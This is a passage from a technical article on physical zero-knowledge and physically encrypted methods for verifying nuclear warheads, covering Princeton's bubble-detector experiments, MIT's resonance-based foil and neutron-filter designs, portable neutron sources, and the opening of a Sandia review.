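Each detector is a glass tube of watery gel with about 4,000 droplets in every cubic centimetre. The droplets are a tenth of a millimetre across and made of octafluorocyclobutane, a fluorocarbon that is normally a gas at room temperature. In the gel it is *superheated*, meaning that it stays liquid above its boiling point, because nothing starts it boiling. A fast neutron can trigger boiling by knocking an atomic nucleus into motion in or near a droplet. The droplet then turns into a bubble about six times as wide.

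At 21 °C, only neutrons of at least 1 MeV produce bubbles in the detectors, and gamma rays have no effect. This threshold changes with temperature, so the team kept the hall within about a third of a degree of 20.8 °C.

Bubbles from successive exposures add up in a tube because each exposure uses up few droplets. The part of the tube the team counted held roughly 21,000 droplets, and a four-minute exposure turned about 0.6 percent of them into bubbles. Almost as many droplets remain for the next exposure, so it adds bubbles at nearly the same rate. In good storage the bubbles can last for years, according to the group's 2014 paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management.

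To reset a tube, the operator pressurizes the gel to 500 pounds per square inch, about 34 atmospheres, for ten minutes. To test whether this changes how a tube responds, the team gave one batch of tubes a series of increasing doses and reset the tubes before each dose, while a second batch kept its bubbles from dose to dose. They found no detectable difference in response between the two batches.

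The gel both registers and stores the count, so the detector has no chip in which a host could hide a switch or an inspector could hide a memory. The neutron generator and the camera that photographs the bubbles do contain electronics. According to the 2014 paper, these are much less sensitive because they never hold classified information and inspectors could study them for as long as they liked.

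### Cubes under a hood

The neutrons came from a generator that fuses deuterium and tritium and emits about 100 million neutrons a second at 14 MeV. The generator sat inside a thick plastic cylinder with a slot that let out a flat fan of neutrons. Seven detectors stood in a row 110 centimetres from the source, with the test item in between, so each radiograph consisted of seven numbers.

Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel stood in for a warhead, under an aluminium hood that imitated a closed container. Steel weakens a beam of 14 MeV neutrons by 44 percent and aluminium by 27 percent, though the 2016 paper gives these figures for one inch of metal and the team's earlier report gives them for two. The earlier report, *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* by Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, describes a trial run in 2015 and shows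 how the cubes were arranged. The reference item had three columns, one with a single aluminium cube, one with two aluminium cubes and one with two steel cubes.

Philippe first acted as the host. He took ten radiographs of the reference item, worked out how many bubbles each position still needed, and exposed bare detectors to the beam until they had that many. He then placed an item under the hood and exposed the preloaded detectors behind it. A single exposure without an item would have produced only about 120 bubbles per tube, so the team repeated every measurement ten times and added up the results, which gave an effective *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,191.

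### Turning bubbles into reliable counts

The exposures were small because bubbles are hard to count. A commercial reader photographed each tube and its software counted the bubbles, but in a flat picture one bubble can hide behind another. If a tube holds *b* bubbles, and *B* is the largest number the picture could ever show, the average number visible is

*b*<sub>vis</sub> = *B*(1 − e<sup>−*b*/*B*</sup>)

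Nearly all bubbles are visible when there are few, but the visible count levels off at *B* as their number grows. The team fitted this curve to exposures without an item and used it to calculate the actual number of bubbles from the visible count. When preparing the preloads, they treated the curve as a straight line, which put the preloads off by less than 2 percent, or at most a dozen bubbles for an average preload of about 600.

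The tubes also differed in efficiency, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percent, even though they came from the same batch and the team had picked the best-matched 14 out of 21. On a total of 1,191 bubbles, that is 44 bubbles, more than the 35 or so that random counting noise would cause. Without a correction, a genuine item could have looked like a hoax, so the team measured each tube's response in ten exposures with nothing in the beam and adjusted the results.

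The adjustment added noise of its own, because the calibration counts are random too. Four sources of variance contribute to each final reading:

- the calibration, *N*<sub>max</sub>
- the radiographs of the reference item, *N*<sub>ref</sub>
- the preload, *N*<sub>max</sub> − *N*<sub>ref</sub>
- the exposure of the inspected item, which for a genuine item is *N*<sub>ref</sub> again

These contributions to the variance add up to 2*N*<sub>max</sub> + *N*<sub>ref</sub>, or 2,964 on average across the seven positions. In the ideal protocol only the last two remain, and their sum is *N*<sub>max</sub>, or 1,191. The readings in this experiment therefore had a standard deviation about 1.6 times the minimum. More calibration exposures would reduce the first contribution and make the test more sensitive. More radiographs of the reference item would reduce the second.

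### The five results

To compare an item with the reference, Philippe and colleagues squared each detector's deviation from *N*<sub>max</sub>, divided it by the expected variance and added up the seven results:

*T* = Σ<sub>*i*=1…7</sub> (*N*<sub>*i*</sub> − *N*<sub>max</sub>)² / (2*N*<sub>max</sub> + *N*<sub>ref,*i*</sub>)

A genuine item should score about 7. The p-value is the probability that a genuine item would score at least as high as the hidden item did, so a very small p-value is a reason to suspect that the hidden item is not genuine.

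| Item under the hood | *T* | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference item | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453.35 | below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The genuine item's readings scattered around *N*<sub>max</sub> as the theory predicts, with an average squared deviation of 2,646, close to the expected 2,964. The team fairly describes this as consistent with an inspector learning nothing, but seven readings cannot rule out a small leak. Each reading had a standard deviation of about 54 bubbles, which would hide a preload error of 1 percent of *N*<sub>max</sub>, or 12 bubbles. Such an error could still become detectable if the host repeated it over many inspections.

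The experiment measured all four hoaxes with detectors that held the negative of the reference item, so it tested whether a mismatch is visible once it occurs. It did not test the case where the host also prepares a matching negative for the hoax, which the inspector's random assignment has to address.

Three of the hoaxes would have failed under any threshold the parties might reasonably choose, but the result for the aluminium cube depends on the threshold. A genuine item would score as high as the cube's 17.88 about once in 77 tests, so this hoax fails at the 5 percent alarm threshold the group had used in its simulations but passes at 1 percent.

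A loose threshold can make honest hosts fail, though. If a host presents 25 genuine items and each has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or 72 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is still 22 percent. For results of this size, Philippe's group recommends a tighter criterion or repeated testing. A retest helps because a genuine item that scored badly by chance will probably score around 7 the next time. If the hoax scored 17.88 again in an independent test, the combined p-value would be about 0.001.

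The trial run had already shown the same weakness. With an *N*<sub>max</sub> of only 154, single inspections detected the three larger alterations but did not always give a clear result for the aluminium cube, so the team had to average five inspections to detect it.

The change was also large by the standards of a warhead inspection. If the reference item was the one from the trial run, it had five cubes, and replacing one of the two steel cubes with aluminium removed about a fifth of its mass. In the earlier simulations, the group had looked for substitutions of 7 percent and found that detecting them might require an *N*<sub>max</sub> of 32,000.

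### What the cubes left out

In Princeton University's announcement of the results, *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate novel physical technique* (2016), Goldston called the experiment "a proven practical example" of what had been a theoretical idea. His description holds for the basic step of adding an exposure to a preload, but the objects contained no uranium or plutonium, and the team measured them from one direction and at one neutron energy. A single row of detectors also gives a profile instead of a picture, so the experiment could not show how well the method would locate a missing part in two dimensions.

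A real warhead in its container could also let far fewer neutrons through than the trial-run item, whose thickest part was about ten centimetres of steel. That would make flaws harder to detect, because the noise in a reading depends on *N*<sub>max</sub>, however little the item transmits. If *N*<sub>max</sub> is 1,000, the noise is about 32 bubbles. A flaw that raises the transmission by a tenth then adds 50 bubbles where half the neutrons get through, but only 5 where one in twenty does.

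Because the experiment used no fissile material, it also did not address a known weakness of 14 MeV neutrons, which hardly distinguish one isotope from another. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* (2019), Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers developing a rival system credited the 2016 method with the highest level of information security but described it as "not fully sensitive to isotopic hoaxes". A host could exploit this by replacing weapon-grade material with a less valuable mixture of isotopes in the same shape.

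### Better counting and two-dimensional images

The group first worked on counting more bubbles. *Advanced Superheated Bubble Detector Test Bench for Zero-Knowledge Warhead Verification* (Labrum, Philippe and Goldston, 2016) describes a turntable that rotates a tube in front of a camera. As the tube turns, each bubble stays at the same height but moves from side to side by an amount that depends on its distance from the axis, so two bubbles that overlap in one picture separate in another. The group aimed to count about 1,000 bubbles in one tube. *Improved Experimental Setup for the Read Out of Superheated Emulsion Bubble Detectors* (Rao, Hepler and Goldston) reports that rotation let the group count far past the point where overlap had spoiled the earlier results, and presents a design for a faster version that uses video.

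The group also built a stronger neutron source called Excalibur (Experiment for Calibration with Uranium). It produces up to 820 million neutrons a second, about eight times as many as the generator in the 2016 experiment. Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2022) used it to test tubes laid sideways across the beam (*Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification*). Bubble density changed along the tube where the test object changed material, which suggests that a single tube could resolve details of a few millimetres.

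In a later test, described in *Solving the Rubik's Cube*, Jeon, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) put 16 bubble detectors in a four-by-four grid behind a four-inch cube. The cube had eight small steel blocks at its centre, surrounded by polyethylene blocks. The team then swapped some of the steel for aluminium or polyethylene. The first results showed the general trends, and their overall count rates agreed reasonably well with simulations, but the team still needed higher counts and a better calibration between detectors. In theory, radiographs from just two sides would be enough to work out how opaque each of the eight central blocks is, so ordinary radiographs, without preloads, would quickly give away a simple design.

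Some newer systems replace the preload with a mask. In *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties*, Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory applied a mask directly to the screen that turns neutrons into light, and set out to test in the laboratory how well it removes spatial information from the image. This avoids preparing and counting hundreds of tubes but brings back an electronic camera, which records only light that has passed through the mask.

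### Detecting fissile material with two neutron energies

To distinguish isotopes, the group proposed also illuminating the object with neutrons of a second energy, around 100,000 electronvolts (100 keV), in *Two-Color Neutron Detection for Zero-Knowledge Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Yan, 2015). These neutrons readily split uranium-235 and plutonium-239 but rarely split uranium-238. Each fission releases neutrons with energies in the MeV range. A detector that responds only to these faster neutrons registers the fissions but not the beam, so an item with too little fissile material produces too few counts. In simulations of detectors with thresholds of 100 and 500 keV, the method could distinguish materials well.

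Bubble detectors suit this method because their threshold is 1 MeV. They would still need a preload to hide the number of fissions, but the parties could no longer use the count with no item in the beam as the agreed total, because that count would be close to zero. The parties would have to choose a number higher than any genuine item produces.

To supply the slower neutrons, Excalibur's operators close the channel for the 14 MeV beam, so the neutrons have to pass through a thick steel cylinder and lose most of their energy. The change takes less than an hour. *Characterizing the Experiment for Calibration with Uranium (Excalibur) Neutron Source* (Jeon, Gilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89 percent of the neutrons measured in this mode had energies below 0.8 MeV. The 2022 tests had already confirmed that bubble detectors form far fewer bubbles in this mode, which is necessary if the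 bubbles are to come mainly from fission.

The remaining step is to put fissile material in front of the source. In his *Research Statement* (2024), Glaser expected to receive enriched uranium late that year and begin "a fundamentally new series of experiments". The 2025 paper, which appeared in a journal in March 2026, still describes these experiments as planned, and the group does not appear to have published results from them since.

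## The MIT systems of secret foils and filters

The Princeton group is still developing a way to tell isotopes apart. A group at MIT designed its systems to do this from the start, to catch swaps that fast neutrons could miss. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) gives the example of a host that replaces a warhead's pit with one made of reactor-grade plutonium. The original pit is about 93 percent plutonium-239, while reactor-grade plutonium is easier to get and contains much less of that isotope.

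Such a swap is an *isotopic hoax*, in which a cheaper material replaces a valuable one in much the same shape. A *geometric hoax* has the right isotopes in the right amounts, but in a shape that would not work in a weapon. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) gives the example of rough slabs of plutonium instead of precisely machined shells. An inspection has to catch both kinds of hoax.

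Between 2016 and 2019 the MIT researchers published three designs that use *physical encryption*. The host puts an object of secret composition into the beam along with the inspected item. The instruments record only the combined effect of the two, so there is no raw measurement of the item to guard. The inspector measures the reference item first and then the inspected item, with the same secret object in place both times. If the readings differ by more than chance would explain, the item fails.

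Unlike in the Princeton protocol, the host cannot prepare a preload to match a hoax, because the measurements of both items use the same secret object. To cheat, the host would have to alter or swap that object between the two measurements, so both sides watch it until they have finished.

### A foil that glows

All three designs rely on *resonances*, which are energies at which a nucleus is especially likely to absorb a passing particle. Each isotope has its own set. A beam with a broad range of energies comes out of an object with narrow gaps at these energies, much as sunlight has dark lines where gases in the Sun's atmosphere have absorbed it. The positions of the gaps identify the isotopes, and their depth depends on how much of each isotope the beam has crossed.

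*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes the earliest design, which uses high-energy X-rays. A nucleus that absorbs an X-ray photon at a resonance soon emits another photon, usually of the same or slightly lower energy. This process is called *nuclear resonance fluorescence*. For uranium and plutonium, the useful resonances lie around 2 million electronvolts, but each is only about 1 electronvolt wide. Even a good germanium detector blurs energies by about a thousand electronvolts, so it could not directly detect the narrow gap that this absorption leaves in the beam.

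A second piece of the same isotope can reveal the gap, because it responds at exactly the energies that the warhead has removed. After passing through the warhead, the X-rays strike a foil that contains the isotopes of interest. The foil emits photons at its resonant energies, and detectors off to the side count them. The more plutonium-239 the warhead contains, the fewer photons of the right energy reach the foil, and the fewer it emits at the plutonium lines. Thick lead shields block radiation travelling straight from the warhead to the detectors.

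The foil also encrypts the measurement, because the host chooses its thickness and keeps it secret. According to slides by Danagoulian, in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, the two sides agree on which isotopes the foil contains, and the inspector may look at it. The inspector brings the detectors and electronics, which the host can check. Lines from the agreed isotopes must appear in the spectrum, so the host cannot use a useless foil undetected.

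### One reading, two unknowns

A simplified form of the equation that Vavrek's group uses shows how the foil protects the warhead. Let *D* be the thickness of an isotope in the warhead and *X* its thickness in the foil. Let *μ* be how strongly the isotope absorbs at one resonance, and let *K* stand for the strength of the beam and the sensitivity of the detectors. The count in that line is then

*R* = *K* × e<sup>−*μD*</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−*μX*</sup>)

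The middle factor is the share of the beam that gets through the warhead, and the last is the share of that transmitted beam that the foil turns into glow. Suppose *K* is 1,000, *μ* is 1 per centimetre and the detectors count 200 photons. The warhead might have let through half the beam and the foil might have turned 40 percent of that into glow, which would mean 0.69 centimetres of the isotope in the warhead and 0.51 in the foil. Or the warhead might have let through a quarter and the foil might have turned 80 percent of that into glow, which would mean 1.39 centimetres in the warhead and 1.61 in the foil. Both combinations give 200 photons, as do countless others.

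For the comparison, the inspector doesn't need to know either thickness. Dividing the reading for the inspected item by the reading for the reference item gives

*R*<sub>item</sub> / *R*<sub>ref</sub> = e<sup>−*μ*(*D*<sub>item</sub> − *D*<sub>ref</sub>)</sup>

The foil cancels out of the ratio. A genuine item gives a ratio of 1 whatever its thickness, and an item missing some of the isotope gives a larger ratio.

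The protection fails if the inspector can measure the foil with nothing in front of it, because *D*<sub>item</sub> would then be zero and the ratio would reveal the thickness of the reference item. The host therefore has to prevent such a measurement. A host that tried to pass off an empty container would reveal the same thickness.

Even an honest inspection reveals a little about the warhead. No foil can turn more than the whole beam into glow, so a reading of 200 out of 1,000 means that at least a fifth of the beam came through the warhead. The warhead can therefore hold at most 1.61 centimetres of the isotope. A thicker warhead in front of the same foil would also give a lower reading, whereas in a zero-knowledge proof the readings would look the same for every genuine warhead. According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, the protocol can confirm a warhead's structure and composition without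 revealing either, but Vavrek's group states that it is not zero knowledge.

### What the 2016 simulations promised

Kemp's group tested the idea on a computer model of a Soviet warhead, based on measurements that American and Soviet scientists made in the Black Sea in 1989. A pair of 21-second measurements was enough to detect a set of standard hoaxes with a probability above 99.9 percent (Murphy, 2016, *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting*). In Danagoulian's slides, a hoax that replaced the weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the strongest line by 107 standard deviations, while one that used fuel-grade plutonium, which is closer in composition, changed it by 14.6.

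A measurement from a single direction cannot rule out geometric hoaxes because it captures only the total thickness along the beam's path. The protocol repeats the comparison with both items turned to other angles, and the inspector picks the angles at random so that the host cannot tailor a hoax to them. Scott Kemp told Murphy that the objects still able to pass would be harder to make than a real warhead. That is a mathematical argument about the set of possible hoaxes, and the group's first experiment did not test it.

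### Uranium against lead

Vavrek and colleagues ran the experiment with an electron accelerator at MIT, which produced the X-rays by firing electrons at gold and copper with an energy of 2.52 million electronvolts. The mock warhead was a plate of depleted uranium 3.18 millimetres thick between two layers of plastic, which stood in for the explosives. In the hoax, lead replaced the uranium. The team matched the weight per square centimetre to within 1 percent, so an ordinary X-ray image would hardly have shown a difference. The foil consisted of another 3.18 millimetres of depleted uranium, followed by aluminium.

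The team added up the counts in six uranium lines and divided the difference between each item's total and its reference's by the uncertainty of that difference. The result, in standard deviations, should usually lie between −2 and 2 for a genuine item.

| Item | Difference in uranium | Difference in aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in place of uranium | 7.9 | −0.1 |
| The same lead hoax, measured again | 9.8 | 1.7 |
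| Genuine item | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Double thickness, all lead | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Double thickness, half lead | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The amount of aluminium was the same throughout, and its line stayed within two standard deviations. The group suggests an alarm threshold of 3 if catching hoaxes has priority, and all the hoaxes exceed it. A threshold of 5 better protects honest hosts, but the half hoax would pass. Each measurement took about an hour.

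The genuine item's 1.7 came from measuring the thin reference item again the following day, and Vavrek's group attributes most of the difference to changes in the beam. The uranium count for the repeated lead hoax rose by almost the same amount, which supports this explanation. More data would not solve the problem. If the beam caused the whole shift, four times as much data would have halved the statistical uncertainty and raised the 1.7 to about 3.5, enough to fail a genuine item at the lower threshold. A real inspection would need a steadier beam than this old accelerator could supply, or reference measurements just before and after each item.

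The experiment replaced uranium with lead, so it did not test the hoax that motivated the method, in which one isotope replaces another of the same element. The method would probably detect that hoax too, since lead produces no lines in this range and the wrong isotope would produce none at the correct isotope's energies. The experiment did not test geometric hoaxes either, because it measured flat plates from only one direction.

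### From thin plates to a warhead

Real warheads are far thicker than the plates and plastic in the experiment, which weighed 11 or 17 grams per square centimetre. Published models of warheads range from about 50 to about 200. The strongest lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are also two to five times weaker than the uranium-238 lines the team measured. With the laboratory's equipment, inspecting a warhead would have taken thousands of times as long in the worst cases.

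Vavrek's group proposes to make up for this with a modern accelerator that supplies 200 times the current, and with 30 detectors instead of three. The group estimates that such a facility would cost about $5 million. Detecting a lead hoax at five standard deviations would then take 15 to 20 minutes per orientation for one of the thick models, which has a uranium core. The hardest case, a plutonium core inside a thick uranium layer, would take about 5 hours. By the same calculation, the plutonium version of the lighter Black Sea warhead would take about a minute and a half.

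These figures assume that the detectors can always record the next photon. But a germanium detector needs a moment to process each one, and the group calculates that with the Black Sea warhead in place, the stronger beam would keep present-day detectors busy about 90 percent of the time. The measurement would then take about ten times as long, unless the facility used more or faster detectors. Vavrek's (2019) doctoral thesis on the same work summarises the outlook as "on the order of hours".

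### How several lines can betray the thickness

The argument about two unknowns holds only for a single line. Uranium-238 alone produces several lines, and the warhead and foil thicknesses are the same for all of them, so each additional line adds an equation without adding an unknown.

In the earlier example, 0.69 centimetres in the warhead with 0.51 in the foil gave the same count as 1.39 with 1.61. If the isotope has another line at which it absorbs half as strongly, and *K* is unchanged, the thinner combination gives a count of about 159 in that line and the thicker one about 276. An inspector who reads both lines can tell which combination is right and solve for the warhead's thickness.

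Real spectra are noisier and involve more unknowns, so Collins (2018), in *Estimating warhead design properties from multiple resonances in physical cryptographic warhead verification*, simulated how well this attack would work. With a beam of 2.6 million electronvolts, his estimates of the uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in a set of simple warheads were almost always off by less than 100 percent. Even estimates this rough reveal design information that the system was supposed to keep secret. When Collins lowered the beam energy to 2.16 million electronvolts, the errors for plutonium grew substantially.

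Kemp's group had foreseen the problem and proposed adding *encryption plates*, extra layers of warhead materials that the host puts in the beam in front of the warhead. Their thickness is also secret. If the plates contain a thickness Δ*D* of the isotope, every *D* in the equations becomes *D* + Δ*D*. Because the two always appear as a sum, measuring more lines cannot separate them, and the inspector learns at most an upper limit on *D*. With the plates in place, the foil no longer has to be secret. Vavrek's team left the plates out of the experiment because they weaken the beam.

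Even with the plates, the smooth background underneath the lines might reveal information, and nobody had worked out what. This background accounts for most of the photons that the detectors record. In the experiment it differed by only a few percent between the uranium and lead items, which suggests that it reveals little about the material, but Vavrek and colleagues still call a thorough analysis "a vital next step". They also mention electronics that would discard everything except one line per isotope. These would act as a small information barrier that is easier to check than the usual kind.

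### A mask for slow neutrons

Hecla and Danagoulian replaced the X-rays with *epithermal* neutrons, which are much slower than the neutrons in the Princeton beam. Between 1 and 10 electronvolts, the isotopes of uranium and plutonium have resonances about 0.3 electronvolts wide, and instruments can resolve these directly by timing the neutrons. The source emits a short pulse, and the slower neutrons arrive later. A neutron of mass *m* that covers a distance *d* in a time *t* has the energy

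*E* = *m*(*d*/*t*)² / 2

The arrival times therefore give the whole absorption spectrum without a glowing foil. A detector with many pixels could also produce an image, which would show the shape of a bare pit in detail.

To prevent this, the host makes a *reciprocal mask*, a piece of plutonium that is thick where the pit is thin and thin where the pit is thick. Every straight path through both then crosses the same total thickness *D*. For a hollow sphere with outer radius *r*<sub>0</sub> and inner radius *r*<sub>1</sub>, the mask's thickness at a distance *y* from the centre line is

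*d*(*y*) = *D* − 2(√(*r*<sub>0</sub>² − *y*²) − √(*r*<sub>1</sub>² − *y*²)) for *y* < *r*<sub>1</sub>

*d*(*y*) = *D* − 2√(*r*<sub>0</sub>² − *y*²) for *r*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *y* ≤ *r*<sub>0</sub>

Take an imaginary pit with an outer radius of 5 centimetres and an inner radius of 4, and let *D* be 7 centimetres. A neutron that passes through the centre crosses the 1-centimetre wall twice, so the mask is 5 centimetres thick there. A neutron that grazes the cavity crosses 6 centimetres of metal, so the mask there is 1 centimetre thick. At the pit's outer edge, the mask is the full 7 centimetres thick. The mask serves the same purpose as the Princeton preloads, but uses metal instead of bubbles. The host has to guard it as closely, because its shape reveals the pit's. The pit and mask go into opaque boxes, which the parties line up in the beam.

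The design exists only as a simulation with an idealised detector. In it, a weapons-grade pit and a reactor-grade pit of the same shape gave clearly different spectra. Much of the difference came from plutonium-242, which builds up in reactor fuel and absorbs strongly at 4.2 and 8.5 electronvolts. Detecting the reactor-grade hoax at five standard deviations took 100,000 neutrons. The research reactor at MIT could deliver that many in a fraction of a second, and a small accelerator could in about 12 seconds.

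The simulated image of pit and mask was not quite flat, because some neutrons scatter on their way through. Hecla and Danagoulian therefore compared it with a simulated flat plate of the same thickness and found no significant difference at 100,000 neutrons. This supports their claim for an exposure of that length, but a much longer one could reveal smaller differences, so the parties would have to limit the exposure.

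A mask made of the same plutonium as the pit hides the shape but leaves the composition visible. The host can hide that as well by adding a flat slab of a different grade. The simulations compared three combinations, in which pit and mask together were 5 centimetres thick and the slab 2:

- pit and mask with 93 percent plutonium-239, slab with 41 percent
- pit, mask and slab all with 78 percent
- pit and mask with 70 percent, slab with about 98 percent

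In each case the average along the beam is about 78 percent, and the spectra were indistinguishable even with 10 million neutrons. The inspector would know only that the pit's share of plutonium-239 lay between 70 and 93 percent, and a thicker slab would widen that range.

Hecla and Danagoulian call the result a physical zero-knowledge proof. The inspector can still work out an upper limit on the mass, but the host can raise that limit until it is useless. Knowing that a pit holds less than 10 kilograms of plutonium, for example, is no use, because about 6 are enough for a critical mass. The claim is weaker on soundness. The paper does not prove that only the genuine pit could pass, and leaves that for later work. One image cannot distinguish objects that have the same thickness along every path but a different arrangement in depth, and ruling those out could take images from three directions,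 each with its own mask.

### The single-pixel filter

Machining a negative of every pit would take a lot of work. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, dropped both the mask and the image. Their single-pixel detector records the energies of arriving neutrons but not their positions. The host chooses a stack of flat plates to serve as the encrypting filter, and the inspector measures only the spectrum of the item and filter together.

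They tested it at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where an accelerator produced 25 neutron pulses a second. The detector was 15 metres away, and neutrons of 50 electronvolts reached it after about 150 microseconds and those of 1 electronvolt after about a millisecond. They couldn't use plutonium at a university, so they used molybdenum in place of plutonium-239 and tungsten in place of plutonium-240. The reference item was a cylinder 5 centimetres across, with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 millimetres of tungsten, about the proportions of the two isotopes in weapons-grade plutonium.

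Two hoaxes had the same shape but more tungsten, to imitate a poorer grade of plutonium. The third hoax was a box with the same layers as the cylinder. Both the box and the cylinder were wider than the beam, so they should have looked identical from the front.

Engel and Danagoulian compared each pair of spectra using the same kind of sum of squares that Philippe's group used for its bubble counts. The table gives the sum divided by the number of energy bins. For two identical items, this value should be close to 1, and with about 1,200 bins, chance would rarely move it by more than 0.1.

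| Item | Rotation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, half tungsten | 0° | 4.58 | reject |
| Cylinder, nine-tenths tungsten | 0° | 9.33 | reject |
| Box | 0° | 0.98 | accept |
| Box | 45° | 1.25 | reject |
| Box | 90° | 1.46 | reject |
| Genuine cylinder | 0° | 0.94 | accept |
| Genuine cylinder | 45° | 0.92 | accept |
| Genuine cylinder | 90° | 0.99 | accept |

Each measurement took about 5 minutes. The box passed from the front, as expected, but failed once it was turned at an angle. The genuine cylinder passed every time, even though the accelerator had to restart during one comparison.

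Every rotation needs a new filter, so that each new measurement adds a new unknown. If the filter stayed the same, the inspector could divide the reference item's spectrum at one angle by its spectrum at another. The filter would cancel out and leave the change in thickness, which is information about the item's shape.

Rotation cannot distinguish some hollow spheres from each other, because a sphere looks the same from every side. Engel and Danagoulian point out that spheres with equally thick walls but different radii would give the same signal when they turn about their centres. Real pits may well be hollow spheres, so the inspector would also have to shift the items sideways by a random amount, which the experiment did not try.

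Engel and Danagoulian aim to protect the useful information, though not necessarily all of it, and say they do not claim zero knowledge. In simulations based on their data, a filter with 1.8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium was enough to obscure the pit's mass, which could have been anything from zero to well above a critical mass. The same simulations indicated that 5-minute measurements would detect a reactor-grade pit, or one up to 2 millimetres too small.

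The spectrum could also reveal that a pit contains an element the inspector did not know about. The host can prevent this by adding samples of every element with resonances in the spectrum's energy range to the filter, so that nobody can tell whether a line comes from the pit or the filter. Alternatively, a rotating shutter could block all neutrons outside an agreed band of energies.

There is also the question of who can trust the detector. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector supply *n* copies of the equipment. The host takes *n* − 2 of them apart, and the parties use the last two. An inspector who rigged two copies would get both past the host with a probability of

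2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

or 1 in 45 for ten copies. The formula is somewhat flattering, because an inspector might rig only one. A single rigged copy survives with a probability of 2/*n*, which is 1 in 5. Physical encryption makes this less serious than it would be for an information barrier, since even a rigged detector receives only neutrons that have already passed through the filter.

### Why the core has to come out first

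X-rays of 2 million electronvolts and the Princeton group's fast neutrons can pass through an assembled warhead, but epithermal neutrons cannot, because the explosive around the pit is full of hydrogen, which scatters them. In HMX, a common explosive, they travel an average of about 1.8 centimetres between collisions. One published estimate of a Soviet design puts the explosive at 6.5 centimetres thick. The beam would have to cross it on both sides of the pit, so only about one neutron in a thousand would get through. A beryllium shell around the plutonium would weaken the beam further.

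Both neutron designs therefore start with the host dismantling the reference warhead and the inspected warhead in a room that the inspector cannot see into. Nobody can bring anything into the room or take anything out. In Hecla and Danagoulian's design, the host puts each warhead's pit in a marked box and its other parts in an unmarked one. The inspector then uses a Geiger counter to confirm that the unmarked boxes are not radioactive, so the pits must be in the marked ones.

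Testing only the pit makes the measurement easier but limits what it can prove. It can show that two pits match, but inspectors must rely on seals and surveillance to conclude that a complete warhead was dismantled in that room. The foil method could in principle test the whole weapon, but it would need a large accelerator and possibly hours of beam time.

### Portable neutron sources

A 15-metre university beamline is impractical at a dismantlement site, so later work has concentrated on smaller sources. A simulation, *Feasibility study of a compact Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis instrument* (2019), suggested that a commercial deuterium–tritium neutron generator could be used if plastic slowed its neutrons down. Klein, Naqvi and colleagues, including Robert Goldston of the Princeton group, then showed that this worked in *Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis with a Compact Deuterium-Tritium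 Neutron Generator* (2020). Over a distance of 2.6 metres, they identified silver, cadmium, tungsten, indium and depleted uranium by their resonances in tens of minutes. The generator's pulses were too long to resolve resonances much above 50 electronvolts, but many of the important ones for uranium and plutonium lie below that.

Tests on weapons-usable material followed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured highly enriched uranium and reactor-grade plutonium with a 2-metre system. Each result took two hours, including one hour of measurement without the target. They estimated the uranium's enrichment at 94.6 ± 4.8 percent, against a true value of about 93 percent. They estimated that the plutonium contained 23 percent plutonium-240, against a true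 value of 18.5 percent. This was accurate enough to identify it as reactor-grade, though the error was about three times the stated uncertainty. They also underestimated the total mass of uranium by about a quarter.

These measurements used no filter. They show that a portable instrument can distinguish the materials. They also show how much an inspector could learn about a bare pit if the host left the filter out.

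Kowitt and colleagues brought back a filter, using an analog circuit that counts neutrons in only two time windows. One window covers a uranium-235 resonance at 8.8 electronvolts, and the other covers an energy range where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. Dividing the first count by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The encrypting foil was made of strips of uranium enriched to 19.8 percent. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

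That result comes from the two days when the neutron generator ran steadily. On the day in between, its output drifted, and the uncorrected readings differ by only about three standard deviations. Kowitt's group could correct for the drift only by connecting a digital recorder, the kind of device the circuit is meant to replace. Counting in both windows at once would make the ratio insensitive to slow drift, and the group plans to build this into the analog hardware. The group has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or a geometric hoax.

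## The Sandia review of reference warheads, leaks and failed tests

On 3 September 2014, a panel of nine specialists met in Albuquerque to look for weaknesses in the Princeton protocol, which had appeared in *Nature* ten weeks earlier. Eight worked on cryptography, radiation detection or arms control at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The ninth, Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos, had already taken part in an exercise in which the Princeton group asked outsiders to try to defeat the protocol.

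The panel examined the 2012 and 2014 designs on paper and did no experiments. It published its findings in the tabletop report by Marleau and colleagues and in a shorter conference paper, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs are a useful model for warhead inspections, but that the analogy "breaks down quickly".

### Ten empty containers

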